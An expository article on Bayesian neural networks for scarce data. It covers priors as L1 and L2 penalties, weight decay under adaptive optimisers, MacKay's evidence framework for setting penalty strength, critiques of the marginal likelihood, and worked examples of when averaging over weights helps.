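# Learning a distribution over neural network weights when training data is scarce

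## The problem of fitting a network to few examples

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a row of measurements, into a prediction. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training means finding weights that reproduce the known answers in a set of examples. Training usually produces a single value for each weight, called a point estimate. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over the weights and averages its predictions over that distribution. Researchers have worked on such networks since the early 1990s, partly because the averaging should help when examples are few, as they often are when each answer requires a biopsy, a laboratory test or an hour of an expert's time. Whether it does help depends on how "few" and "help" are defined.

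### Likelihood and overfitting

The simplest network design is a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a fixed non-linear function. Jospin, Laga and colleagues write this operation as $l_i = s_i(W_i l_{i-1} + b_i)$ in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*. The constants $b_i$ are also adjustable, and people usually count them among the weights.

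Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, treat the whole function as a probability model $P(y \mid x, w)$: given an input $x$ and weights $w$, the network assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$. In classification the outputs are probabilities for the classes and add up to one. In regression, where the answer is a number, the output is the centre of a Gaussian bell curve. Now take a training set $D$ of $n$ examples. The likelihood of a weight setting is the probability that the model with those weights assigns to the answers that actually occurred:

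$$P(D \mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x_i, w)$$

Maximum-likelihood training searches for the $w$ that maximizes this product, or in practice its logarithm. The computer calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the log-likelihood, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that increases it, and repeats.

A high likelihood on the training set does not guarantee good predictions. The goal is a low test error, which is the average error on examples not used in training. Overfitting occurs when training adapts the weights to chance features of the training sample, making the test error higher than it needed to be.

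Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates this with polynomials. If a handful of points lie near a straight line, a polynomial with powers up to $x^{15}$ can pass through all of them in many ways, but most of those curves swing wildly between the points. Wilson fitted three kinds of polynomial to three problems at a range of training-set sizes: second-order, plain 15th-order, and 15th-order with a penalty that grows with the power of $x$. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the other two at every size. So flexibility does harm when it comes without a preference among the settings that fit the data equally well. A model can also reach zero training error and still predict new cases well, which *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes as "benign overfitting".

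When a network is fitted to few examples, another sample of the same size would have led to different weights, and a point estimate doesn't show how different they would have been. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) attributes part of the overconfidence of ordinary networks to this loss of information.

### Bayes' rule for weights

The Bayesian remedy starts from a prior $p(w)$, a probability distribution over weight settings that the modeller assumes before seeing the data. Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood to give the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data have come in:

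$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{P(D)}$$

The denominator is the marginal likelihood, or evidence. It is the probability of the training data averaged over the prior:

$$P(D) = \int P(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw$$

For a new input $x$, the predictive distribution averages the network's output over the posterior:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \int P(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Suppose a network has only two possible weight settings, A and B, each with a prior probability of one half, and the training data have likelihood 0.03 under A and 0.01 under B. The marginal likelihood is then 0.02, and the posterior is 75% for A and 25% for B. For a new patient, the predicted probability of disease is 90% under A and 20% under B. Maximum likelihood selects A, so its prediction is 90%. The predictive distribution averages over both settings and gives 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 72.5%. With ten times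 as many examples favouring A at the same rate, the odds on A would be about 59,000 to 1, and the average would also be about 90%. The two methods differ noticeably only when the data leave real doubt between settings that disagree about the new case.

A real network has thousands to billions of weights, too many for anyone to compute these integrals exactly. Blundell and colleagues describe the exact average as an ensemble of infinitely many networks. In practice, practitioners draw a limited number of weight settings from the posterior, or from a substitute for it, and average the resulting outputs.

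### What counts as scarce

A hundred examples can be enough for one problem but far too few for another, partly because some problems are noisier. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) gives two cases for the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example. If two equally common classes lie far apart, the expected error after $n$ examples is $2^{-n}$, or about one in a million after twenty. If the classes overlap, so that the same input can carry either label, the error can approach its limit much more slowly. In the paper's example the limit is one third, and after twenty examples the error is still about 0.003 above it.

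The expected loss also depends on the flexibility of the model. Viering and Loog report a result by Amari and Murata for models with $d$ parameters, scored by the log-probability they give to the right answer. When the number of examples $n$ is large, the expected loss exceeds the best possible loss by about $d/2n$. A model with 1,000 parameters would need roughly 10,000 examples to come within 0.05 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) of the best score. The formula assumes a large sample, so it is unreliable for a network with a million weights and 500 examples. Amari and Murata obtained the same term for maximum likelihood and for Bayesian prediction, so any advantage from averaging over parameters in such models has to appear before $n$ is large compared with $d$.

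Pre-training, in which a network first learns from a large body of other data, also changes how many examples the network needs. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) measures this effect as "effective data transferred", the number of additional examples that a network of the same size, trained from scratch, would have needed to reach the same loss. *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (Riachi, Rasul and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar measure to T5, a language model adapted to forecast time series. Networks that started from the language model's weights did better than those that started from random weights, whose loss eventually stopped falling even with more data.

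Among versions with 60, 220 and 770 million parameters, larger pre-trained networks did better when data were scarce, but larger networks that started from random weights did no better than smaller ones. The number of weights is therefore a poor measure of a pre-trained network's flexibility. Pre-training does not always help immediately. A version of T5 with extra training in following instructions did worse than a network that started from random weights for the first 6 million tokens (units of training data).

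### Accuracy, probabilities and data efficiency

Advocates of weight uncertainty make at least three claims for it, often together. They say it lowers the error rate, improves the network's predicted probabilities, and increases data efficiency, meaning that the network needs fewer examples to reach a given performance.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) scores the probabilities. For one prediction, it is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. A probability of 0.9 scores 0.11 nats, 0.5 scores 0.69 and 0.01 scores 4.6, so NLL heavily penalizes confident errors. Calibration is a narrower property. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Their main measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average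 confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless, for example if it gives each of two equally common classes a probability of 50% every time.

These scores can move in opposite directions. When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, its test error fell from 29% to 27% over one stretch of training while its test NLL got worse. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) explains how this can happen. To classify an example correctly, a network only has to give the right class more probability than any other, but the NLL keeps falling until that probability reaches one. Training therefore keeps raising the network's confidence after its answers are already right, and on new examples some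 of that confidence is misplaced. Guo and colleagues also found that strengthening the L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, kept improving calibration well past the strength that gave the best accuracy.

Better uncertainty estimates are weak evidence that a network can learn from fewer examples, and the literature does not always distinguish the two. Jospin and colleagues credit Bayesian networks with better calibration. They then say that because these networks separate uncertainty about the weights from noise in the data, they are "very data-efficient" and can learn from a small dataset without overfitting. Data efficiency does not follow from that separation, since a network could estimate its uncertainty accurately and still need as many examples as other networks to get the answers right. Elsewhere in the same tutorial, they say that the main aim of such networks is a better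 idea of the uncertainty, not better performance. *Gaussian Neural Networks* (2026) similarly mentions the ability to quantify uncertainty and a lower tendency to overfit in a single sentence.

### Reading a learning curve

Data efficiency is measured with a learning curve, which plots test performance against the number of training examples. Viering and Loog define the curve as the expected loss of a learning method over all training sets of size $n$. To estimate it, one draws a random training set of that size, trains, tests on the remaining examples, and repeats with fresh draws. They recommend retuning each method's settings at every size because the best settings can depend strongly on $n$, so a method trained on 100 examples with a penalty tuned on 10,000 is a weak baseline.

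The numbers below are invented, to show how to read the curves.

| Training examples | Test error, point estimate | Test error, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 24% |
| 200 | 24% | 21% |
| 400 | 19% | 17.5% |
| 800 | 16% | 16% |

With 100 training examples, the averaged network is six percentage points more accurate than the point estimate. The two methods can also be compared on data efficiency, meaning how many examples each needs to reach a given error. To reach 24% error, the averaged network needs 100 examples and the point estimate needs 200. With 400 examples, the difference in accuracy is only 1.5 points, but the point estimate would need about 200 more examples to match the averaged network, assuming its error falls in a straight line between 400 and 800. At 800 examples, the averaged network no longer has an advantage in data efficiency.

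Where the learning curve is flat, a small reduction in error can require much more data. Viering and Loog report that Hestness and colleagues, who worked on translation, language, image and speech tasks, found that error fell as a power of the number of examples, with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. Cutting the error from 20% to 19% then takes about 16% more data if the exponent is −0.35, and about twice the data if it is −0.07. A method reported to halve the data needed may therefore improve accuracy by only one percentage point. The power law also seems to fail at small sample sizes, where networks do little better than guessing, so it is not safe to extrapolate it to the sizes of most interest here.

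Comparing methods at a single training set size, on a single draw of the data, gives very little evidence about data efficiency, and the result may not hold at other sizes. In a comparison of logistic regression with decision trees that Viering and Loog cite, the learning curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with logistic regression ahead on small samples. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) presents a database of learning curves for tabular data, starting from 16 examples. About 14% of the curves either got worse at some point with more data or broke the pattern of diminishing returns. For multilayer perceptrons (plain feedforward networks), the share was 27.9%. A curve that rises and falls may reach the same performance at more than one size, so there may be no single number of examples needed to reach it.

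### The contenders, and what has to be true

An L2 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, which pulls all the weights towards zero. An L1 penalty uses the sum of their absolute values and drives some weights to exactly zero. Blundell and colleagues note that both penalties amount to assuming a prior and keeping only the most probable weights. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, so that no unit can rely too heavily on another. MC dropout also switches units off at prediction time and averages the results of several random passes. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) compares each pass to a draw from the posterior, but warns that dropout only approximates Bayesian inference. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the posterior by optimising an objective (the ELBO) that balances fit to the data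 against distance from the prior. Its best-known form for networks is Bayes by Backprop, by Blundell and colleagues, which learns a mean and a spread for every weight and so doubles the number of parameters. It is still standard teaching, and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) covers it alongside MC dropout in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

A learned distribution over weights can beat a well-tuned point estimate on few examples only if several conditions all hold. Weight settings that fit the data about equally well must make different predictions on new inputs, and averaging those predictions must be more accurate than picking one of them. The distribution that the algorithm finds must be close enough to the real posterior to keep that benefit, which is far from certain when the algorithm treats the weights as independent. The prior must give reasonable probability to functions like the true one,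 especially when data are scarce, because a few examples cannot outweigh a bad prior. Finally, penalties, ordinary dropout or pre-training must not already provide the same gain more easily.

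## L1 and L2 penalties and how their strength is chosen

Of the alternatives to learning a distribution over weights, L1 and L2 penalties take the least computation. Each finds only the most probable set of weights, given the data and some prior, which is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation. Grosse (2021), in *Implicit Regularization and Bayesian Inference*, describes MAP estimation as probably the simplest way to train a Bayesian neural network and the one that takes the least computation.

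### From a prior to a penalty

The marginal likelihood in Bayes' rule does not depend on the weights, so the most probable weights are those that maximise $\log P(D \mid w) + \log p(w)$. Suppose the prior gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $1/\alpha$. The logarithm of that density is $-\alpha w_j^2/2$ plus a constant, and MAP training therefore minimises

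$$-\log P(D \mid w) + \frac{\alpha}{2} \sum_j w_j^2$$

The L2 penalty comes from a Gaussian prior on the weights, and its strength $\alpha$ is the precision of that prior (one over the variance). A Laplace prior, with density $\frac{\lambda}{2} e^{-\lambda |w_j|}$, has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its negative logarithm, summed over the weights, gives the L1 penalty $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$ plus a constant. For linear models, statisticians call the L2 version ridge regression and the L1 version the lasso.

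The likelihood has one factor per example and the prior does not grow, so a fixed prior matters less as examples accumulate. This is easy to miss because many training programs minimise the average loss per example plus $\frac{c}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$, which corresponds to $\alpha = cn$ for $n$ examples. Copying $c$ from a dataset of 10,000 examples to one of 100 therefore makes the prior a hundred times weaker, even though the prior should matter most when data is scarce.

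### One weight, few examples

Take a model with a single weight $w$, where each training answer equals $w$ plus Gaussian noise of variance one. Maximum likelihood estimates $w$ by the average answer, $\bar{y}$. With an L2 penalty, setting the derivative of the penalised loss to zero gives

$$\hat{w}_{L2} = \frac{n}{n+\alpha}\,\bar{y}$$

If the prior variance is also one, the estimate is $n\bar{y}/(n+1)$. That is a shrinkage of one third with two examples and about 1% with a hundred. The L1 penalty gives

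$$\hat{w}_{L1} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |\bar{y}| \le \lambda/n \\ \bar{y} - \operatorname{sign}(\bar{y})\,\lambda/n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The table compares the two estimates for $\alpha = \lambda = 1$.

| Examples | Average answer | L2 estimate | L1 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.396 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.98 | 1.99 |

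The L2 penalty shrinks every estimate by the same proportion, so it never turns a nonzero estimate into zero. The L1 penalty reduces the magnitude of every estimate by the same amount, stopping at zero, which sets small estimates to zero and leaves large ones nearly unchanged. The exact zeros arise because MAP estimation keeps only the peak of the posterior. Under a Laplace prior, the posterior mean of $w$ is zero only if $\bar{y}$ is zero.

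Shrinkage biases the estimate towards zero but makes it less sensitive to noise, and with few examples this often lowers the expected error. With two examples, the expected squared error is 0.5 for the plain average and $2/9 + w^2/9$ for the L2 estimate, where $w$ is the true weight. The L2 error is 0.33 if $w = 1$, and it stays below 0.5 as long as $w$ is within about 1.6 of zero. With a hundred examples and $w = 1$, the L2 penalty reduces the error by only 1%.

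In this example the L2 posterior is Gaussian, so its mean is also its peak. Averaging over the posterior would leave the central prediction unchanged and only widen the error bar. Averaging can improve the central prediction only in models whose output is not a linear function of the weights.

### Many inputs, few of them relevant

With more than one weight, the choice between L1 and L2 depends largely on how many inputs matter. In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) studied logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layer. He proved that if a few inputs are enough to predict well, the number of examples needed with an L1 penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. Going from 100 irrelevant inputs to 10,000 doubles that logarithm, so it would roughly double the number of examples needed.

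Ng proved a much worse result for the L2 penalty, using an argument about rotation. Rotating the inputs replaces them with fixed mixtures of one another while keeping all distances the same. The sum of squared weights does not change if the weights rotate with the inputs, so L2-penalised logistic regression makes the same predictions before and after. The method treats original inputs and mixtures alike, so it gains nothing when only one original input matters. Ng showed that any learning method whose predictions are unchanged by rotation needs, in the worst case, a number of examples at least proportional to the number of inputs, even when the right answer depends only on whether a single input exceeds a threshold.

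Ng's experiments agreed with the theory. He trained on 100 examples with up to 1,000 inputs, only one of them relevant, and averaged the results over at least 100 trials. As the number of inputs grew, the error of the L1 version stayed low, while that of the L2 version quickly approached 50%, which is no better than guessing. L1 also had clearly lower error with three relevant inputs, and when each input had half the influence of the one before it.

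Ng lists ordinary multilayer networks among the methods whose predictions stay the same when the inputs are rotated, if their initial weights are drawn from a spherically symmetric distribution. His lower bound also applies to exact Bayesian averaging if the prior on the first-layer weights is an independent Gaussian for each weight, all with equal variance. Rotating the inputs and those weights together changes neither the likelihood nor the prior, so the predictions stay the same. In a problem with 1,000 inputs and 100 examples, changing the prior may therefore help far more than averaging over the posterior.

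L2 is sometimes the better choice for small samples. Zou warns in *Regularization and Variable Selection via the Elastic Net* that the lasso, which uses the L1 penalty, can do poorly when inputs greatly outnumber observations or are highly correlated. When two inputs are nearly identical, the L1 penalty is the same however the model divides a given total weight between them, so noise determines the split. The L2 penalty is smallest when the weights are equal, so the model averages the two inputs. L2 therefore suits problems in which many inputs each contribute a little, and L1 suits problems in which most contribute nothing.

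### Laplace priors inside a network

Williams (1994), in *Bayesian Regularisation and Pruning using a Laplace Prior*, argued for an L1 penalty on a network's internal weights. Flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a hidden unit usually leaves the network's function unchanged, so a reasonable prior should depend only on a weight's size. Among distributions over sizes with a given mean, the exponential has maximum entropy, meaning it assumes the least. Making positive and negative weights equally likely then gives the Laplace distribution, which corresponds to the L1 penalty. The argument does not apply to biases, which Williams left unpenalised.

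He also showed why the L1 penalty prunes a network. At the end of training, the slope of the data error with respect to a weight must balance the slope of the penalty. The L2 penalty's slope is proportional to the weight and is zero when the weight is zero, so a weight settles at exactly zero only if it would have done so without any penalty. The L1 penalty's slope has the same size for every non-zero weight. If the data error's slope with respect to a weight is smaller than that, the weight goes to zero and the training procedure can delete it.

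Williams tested the L1 penalty on a problem MacKay had used earlier, predicting the position of a two-jointed robot arm from 200 noisy examples. He trained ten networks at each size from 5 to 20 hidden units. Training and test errors levelled off at about 13 units, because the penalty removed most of the extra connections. With MacKay's L2 penalty, training error kept falling as the network grew, and MacKay had to use the marginal likelihood to select a size of 11 or 12 units. Williams's result is good evidence that the L1 penalty makes the network's initial size less important, but weaker evidence that it improves accuracy, since he did not show that his networks predicted better than MacKay's best ones.

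In a harder test, he gave a network 50 hidden units and 201 adjustable parameters to fit 200 examples. Above a modest noise level, it ended up with about as many active units as a network that started with 20.

### Weight decay under adaptive optimisers

People often use "L2 penalty" and "weight decay" as synonyms, and under plain gradient descent they are the same thing. If $g$ is the gradient of the data loss and $\eta$ the step size, a step on the penalised loss is

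$$w \leftarrow w - \eta(g + \alpha w) = (1 - \eta\alpha)\,w - \eta g$$

so each step multiplies the weight by a number slightly below one. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam break this equivalence. Adam divides each weight's gradient by $\sqrt{v}$, a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient as well, and a weight with large gradients gets a weak pull towards zero. Decoupled weight decay, as in the variant AdamW, leaves the penalty out of the loss and shrinks the weights separately. Ignoring momentum, the two updates are

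$$\text{L2 in the loss:}\quad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{g + \alpha w}{\sqrt{v}} \qquad\qquad \text{decoupled:}\quad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{v}} - \eta c\, w$$

If the typical gradients of two weights differ by a factor of 100, the left-hand rule's pull towards zero also differs by a factor of 100 between them, while the decoupled rule shrinks both by the same proportion.

The two rules also converge to different weights. With the penalty in the loss, training converges where $g = -\alpha w$, which is the condition for the MAP weights under a Gaussian prior. The decoupled rule converges where $g = -c\sqrt{v}\,w$. This would be the MAP condition for a prior with a separate precision, $c\sqrt{v}$, for each weight, but those precisions depend on how training proceeds. The weight-decay setting in an AdamW script is therefore not the precision of any prior the modeller chose in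 advance, and formulas that assume MAP weights apply only roughly to such a network.

### What a validation set costs

Ng chose the strength of his penalties by the usual method of holding out 30% of the data, training on the rest at a range of strengths, and keeping the strength with the lowest held-out error. With 100 examples, this leaves 70 for fitting. The held-out error is also noisy. If the true error rate is 20%, an estimate from 30 examples has a standard error of about seven percentage points. This noise does not always lead to a poor choice, since Ng got very similar results when he tuned the strength directly on the test data.

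Cross-validation, which holds out each part of the dataset in turn, wastes fewer examples but multiplies the number of training runs. It also becomes impractical when there are many strengths to set, since trying five values for each of ten layers would mean testing nearly ten million combinations.

### The evidence framework

MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), used Gull and Skilling's method to set the penalty strength, $\alpha$, from the training data alone. The method applies Bayes' rule a second time, to $\alpha$ instead of the weights. Each strength gives a different prior and so a different marginal likelihood, $P(D \mid \alpha)$. If all strengths seem equally plausible beforehand, the best one maximises this likelihood. A very small $\alpha$ gives a prior that covers an enormous range of functions and assigns little probability to the observed data, and a very large $\alpha$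 gives one that covers only functions too flat to fit the data. The maximum lies in between, so the modeller does not need held-out data to detect overfitting.

To compute this integral over the weights, MacKay treated the posterior as a Gaussian centred on the MAP weights $m$, an approach known as the Laplace approximation (unrelated to the Laplace prior). Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the data loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from $m$. With $k$ weights, the approximate log marginal likelihood is

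$$\log P(D \mid \alpha) \approx \log P(D \mid m) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\|m\|^2 + \frac{k}{2}\log\alpha - \frac{1}{2}\log\det(H + \alpha I)$$

The first term is higher when the model fits the data better. The others make up what MacKay calls the Occam factor, roughly the fraction of the prior's volume that remains plausible after seeing the data. A model that needs finely tuned weights has a small Occam factor, which lowers its evidence.

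The maximum has a simple form. Let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $H$ (no relation to the L1 strength $\lambda$). Each one measures how firmly the data fix the weights in one direction. MacKay defines the effective number of parameters as

$$\gamma = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha}$$

A direction that the data determine well adds nearly one to $\gamma$, and a direction that only the prior determines adds nearly zero. At the maximum, $\alpha = \gamma/\|m\|^2$, so the prior variance $1/\alpha$ equals the sum of the squared weights divided by the effective number of weights that the data determine. To find $\alpha$, one starts with a guess, finds $m$, computes $\gamma$, updates $\alpha$ with this formula and repeats.

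Suppose a linear model has three weights, with eigenvalues 100, 10 and 0.1 and maximum-likelihood values 2, 1 and 3. Starting from $\alpha = 1$, the MAP weights are 1.98, 0.91 and 0.27. Then $\gamma$ is 1.99, $\|m\|^2$ is 4.82 and the new $\alpha$ is 0.413. The next update gives 0.411, and $\alpha$ hardly changes after that.

| Eigenvalue | Maximum-likelihood weight | Contribution to $\gamma$ | Final MAP weight |
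|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.996 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.961 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.196 | 0.59 |

The three weights count as about 2.15 parameters. The procedure barely changes the two well-measured weights and shrinks the third, which was large mostly because of noise, by four fifths. In a neural network, the eigenvalues change as the weights change, so training has to continue between updates.

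The integral averages over weights only to choose the penalty strength $\alpha$. The network can then predict with the single weight setting $m$, using the same amount of computation as any other point estimate. A modeller can therefore get this part of the Bayesian benefit without averaging at prediction time. A fair test of averaging should give the point estimate a penalty strength at least as well chosen as the averaged network's.

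MacKay tried the method on 37 noisy points along a curve. The most probable penalty strength was 2.5, with a one-standard-deviation range of 1.3 to 5.0. He also found the strength with the lowest error on each of two test sets, both more than twice the size of the training set. These two strengths differed by more than the width of that range. On such a problem, the training data gave a more precise answer than a validation set too large to set aside from 37 examples.

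### How few examples are too few

The estimate of $\alpha$ is itself uncertain. MacKay gives the variance of $\log\alpha$ as about $2/\gamma$, so with 200 well-measured parameters, $\alpha$ is known to within about 10%. In the three-weight example, it is uncertain by a factor of about 2.6 in either direction.

The method is crude when it estimates a separate strength for each weight, and much safer when many weights share one strength. In the example with unit noise and a single weight, maximising the marginal likelihood gives a prior variance of $\bar{y}^2 - 1/n$, or zero if that is negative. If two examples average 0.6, it is negative, so $\alpha$ becomes infinite and the estimate is exactly zero, even if 0.6 is a plausible value. *Pruning from Adaptive Regularization* (1994) analyses this problem, estimating the mean of a variable with known variance, and shows that such pruning can increase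 the error on new data.

An alternative is to integrate over $\alpha$ instead of using its best value. *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks* argued for this early on, noting that under MacKay's own assumptions the exact posterior is easy to write down, up to a constant. Williams likewise integrated out the strength of the L1 penalty. This leaves a penalty equal to the number of weights times the logarithm of the sum of their absolute values, which is equivalent to readjusting the strength continually during training. MacKay defended using a single value of $\alpha$ as a good approximation when the posterior for $\alpha$ has one strong peak. With few well-measured parameters the peak is broad, so the approximation is least accurate on small datasets.

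Williams cites a remark by MacKay that the Gaussian approximation seemed to break down significantly with fewer than about three examples per parameter. Almost every modern network has far fewer examples per parameter than that.

### Modern versions

For a network with a million weights, the matrix $H$ has a trillion entries. *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (Immer, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) made the calculation practical with approximations to $H$ that need less computation and memory, including one that handles each layer separately and represents its block with two small matrices. The algorithm trains the network on the ordinary MAP loss. After an initial period, it pauses every few epochs (passes through the data) to adjust the penalty strengths by taking several gradient steps on the approximate marginal likelihood, then resumes training.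 Each layer can have its own strength, and the same procedure can set the noise level.

The determinant of the full matrix is easier to compute when the dataset is small, because an algebraic identity replaces it with the determinant of a matrix whose side is the number of examples times the number of outputs. For 100 examples and ten classes, that matrix is 1,000 by 1,000, whatever the size of the network.

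Immer and colleagues report that their method matches or outperforms cross-validation on a range of regression and image-classification tasks. They note that Blundell and colleagues got worse results when they set such quantities through the variational bound. Their method's success is somewhat surprising because the formula assumes that the weights are at the MAP solution, which is not true during training. Immer and colleagues tried a correction for this, but it required more computation and did not work well.

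*Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) later used the method to set a separate strength for each of eight datasets. The values ranged from 2.0 on the regression dataset ENB to 68.1 on CIFAR-10, so a default copied from one problem to another could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

*Joint Model and Data Sparsification via the Marginal Likelihood* (Timans, Möllenhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives every input its own penalty strength, an older idea known as automatic relevance determination. The strength for an irrelevant input can grow without limit, which removes the input. Separate strengths tie the prior to the original inputs, which gives a Gaussian prior some of the selectivity that Ng found in L1. The paper adds a separate noise level for every example, so that outliers count for less. On 128 measurements from a motorcycle crash test, the noise levels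 reduced the typical prediction error from 24.6 to 23.6 and the NLL from 4.67 to 4.61. These gains are small, and the model was a polynomial rather than a network.

Two papers from late 2026 identify conditions under which the automatic choice goes wrong. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) deals with LoRA, a method that adapts a pre-trained model by training small added matrices. If the modeller trains those matrices without a penalty and only then maximises the marginal likelihood, the chosen strength is orders of magnitude too weak. This happens because the formula assumes that the trained weights are the MAP solution under the prior, which is not true of weights trained without a penalty. The paper recommends estimating a strength before training, training with it, and using the marginal likelihood only to refine it. Training under that prior also made the point estimate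 well calibrated, and the strength used for averaging then mattered much less.

Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, describe a fault in the formula. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying its incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes both $\|m\|^2$ and the determinant without changing the network's function. Pal and Rai made 20 such versions of one trained network, and the strengths that the standard method selected for them varied by a factor of 4.14. The fix they propose is to first rescale every unit to a standard ratio of incoming to outgoing weights, which gives the same strength for all 20 versions.

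Those rescalings were artificial, and thorough training under an L2 penalty would tend to undo them, since the balanced version has the smallest sum of squared weights. But the fix also helped a convolutional network that Pal and Rai trained on CIFAR-10 and did not rescale. It lowered the NLL of the network's predictions, averaged over the approximate posterior, from 0.877 to 0.734, while accuracy stayed at about 77%. The fix did not change the predictions of larger networks that were already well balanced.

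### Ranking models by marginal likelihood

MacKay also used the marginal likelihood to compare whole models, such as splines against polynomials or networks of different sizes. Immer and colleagues compared about 40 networks of different widths and depths on each dataset, and found that those with a higher marginal likelihood tended to have higher test accuracy. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) disputes that it is the right measure for this, and reports that its correlation with test performance across trained architectures can be negative.

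Their argument starts from the fact that the marginal likelihood is a product of predictions, one for each example given all the earlier ones:

$$P(D) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(D_i \mid D_1, \ldots, D_{i-1})$$

The first few factors measure how well the model predicts from almost no data. A model with a very vague prior does badly on them, even if it predicts well after a handful of examples. The user, however, only cares how well the model predicts after training on all the data.

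In the one-weight example, suppose 100 data points average 0.5 and the true weight is also 0.5. A vague prior with standard deviation 1,000 gives an estimate of 0.5, and a narrow prior with standard deviation 0.1 gives 0.25. The vague prior predicts better, but the narrow prior's marginal likelihood is about 14 times higher.

Lotfi and colleagues propose a conditional marginal likelihood, which scores only the later examples, given the earlier ones. If the first 50 examples in this case also average 0.5, scoring only the last 50 reverses the order and favors the vague prior by a factor of about 6.5. They call the conditional version a partial remedy and report that it tracks test performance better across a range of dataset sizes and can set thousands of quantities at once, which cross-validation cannot.

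MacKay warned that the marginal likelihood and the test error need not agree, especially when every model under comparison is poor. He regarded disagreement as a useful sign that the prior was wrong and needed replacing. That advice is hard to follow with few examples, because detecting the disagreement takes a large test set.

Choosing a strength for one architecture seems less risky than choosing between architectures, although Lotfi and colleagues report that the marginal likelihood can still underfit or overfit. In Pal and Rai's tests, 20 rescaled versions of one network had similar NLLs (standard deviation 0.0045) even though their strengths varied fourfold. But when they compared networks of two widths, rescaling the narrower one strongly enough reversed the ranking in every comparison. Scarce data also limits the conditional marginal likelihood. Conditioning on too few examples leaves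 the score dependent on the untrained prior, but conditioning on most of them leaves few to score, so the score is noisy, as it is with a small validation set.

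## When averaging over weights predicts better than choosing one setting

Averaging over weights can improve the probabilities attached to a prediction while leaving the best guess unchanged, or it can improve the best guess itself. In a few simple models, one can calculate the size of each effect exactly and see how quickly it fades as training examples accumulate.

### Estimating a single number

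Suppose measurements follow a Gaussian distribution with an unknown mean $\theta$ and a known variance of 1. After $n$ measurements with average $\bar{y}$, we want to predict the next one. The plug-in prediction uses $\bar{y}$ as the true mean, which gives a Gaussian with centre $\bar{y}$ and variance 1. The Bayesian prediction averages over the posterior for $\theta$. Under a flat prior, which weights all values of the mean equally, that posterior has centre $\bar{y}$ and variance $1/n$, so the prediction has the same centre but a variance of $1 + 1/n$.

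The KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. Here it equals the extra NLL that a forecaster pays, on average, for not knowing $\theta$. For a prediction with centre $\bar{y}$ and variance $s^2$, it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\ln s^2 + \frac{1 + (\theta - \bar{y})^2}{s^2} - 1\right]$$

Over repeated datasets, $(\theta - \bar{y})^2$ averages $1/n$. The plug-in prediction sets $s^2 = 1$, so its expected loss is $1/(2n)$. With $s^2 = 1 + 1/n$, the fraction averages to one and cancels the last term, so the expected loss is $\frac{1}{2}\ln(1 + 1/n)$.

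| Measurements | Plug-in loss | Averaged loss | Measurements the plug-in needs to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.347 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 5.5 |
| 50 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 50.5 |

Aitchison published this kind of comparison in 1975. Kuboki, who cites it, explains that the plug-in prediction treats the estimate as exact, so it can seriously understate the spread of future data. In this example averaging does better whatever the true mean is, so the result does not depend on a lucky choice of prior. But the gain is about $1/(4n^2)$, which shrinks much faster than the loss as $n$ grows. Averaging improves the prediction about as much as half an extra measurement would, at any sample size.

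The result depends on the likelihood. If the real noise variance is below $n\ln(1 + 1/n)$, the averaged prediction is too wide and scores worse than the plug-in. That threshold is 0.69 for one measurement and 0.91 for five.

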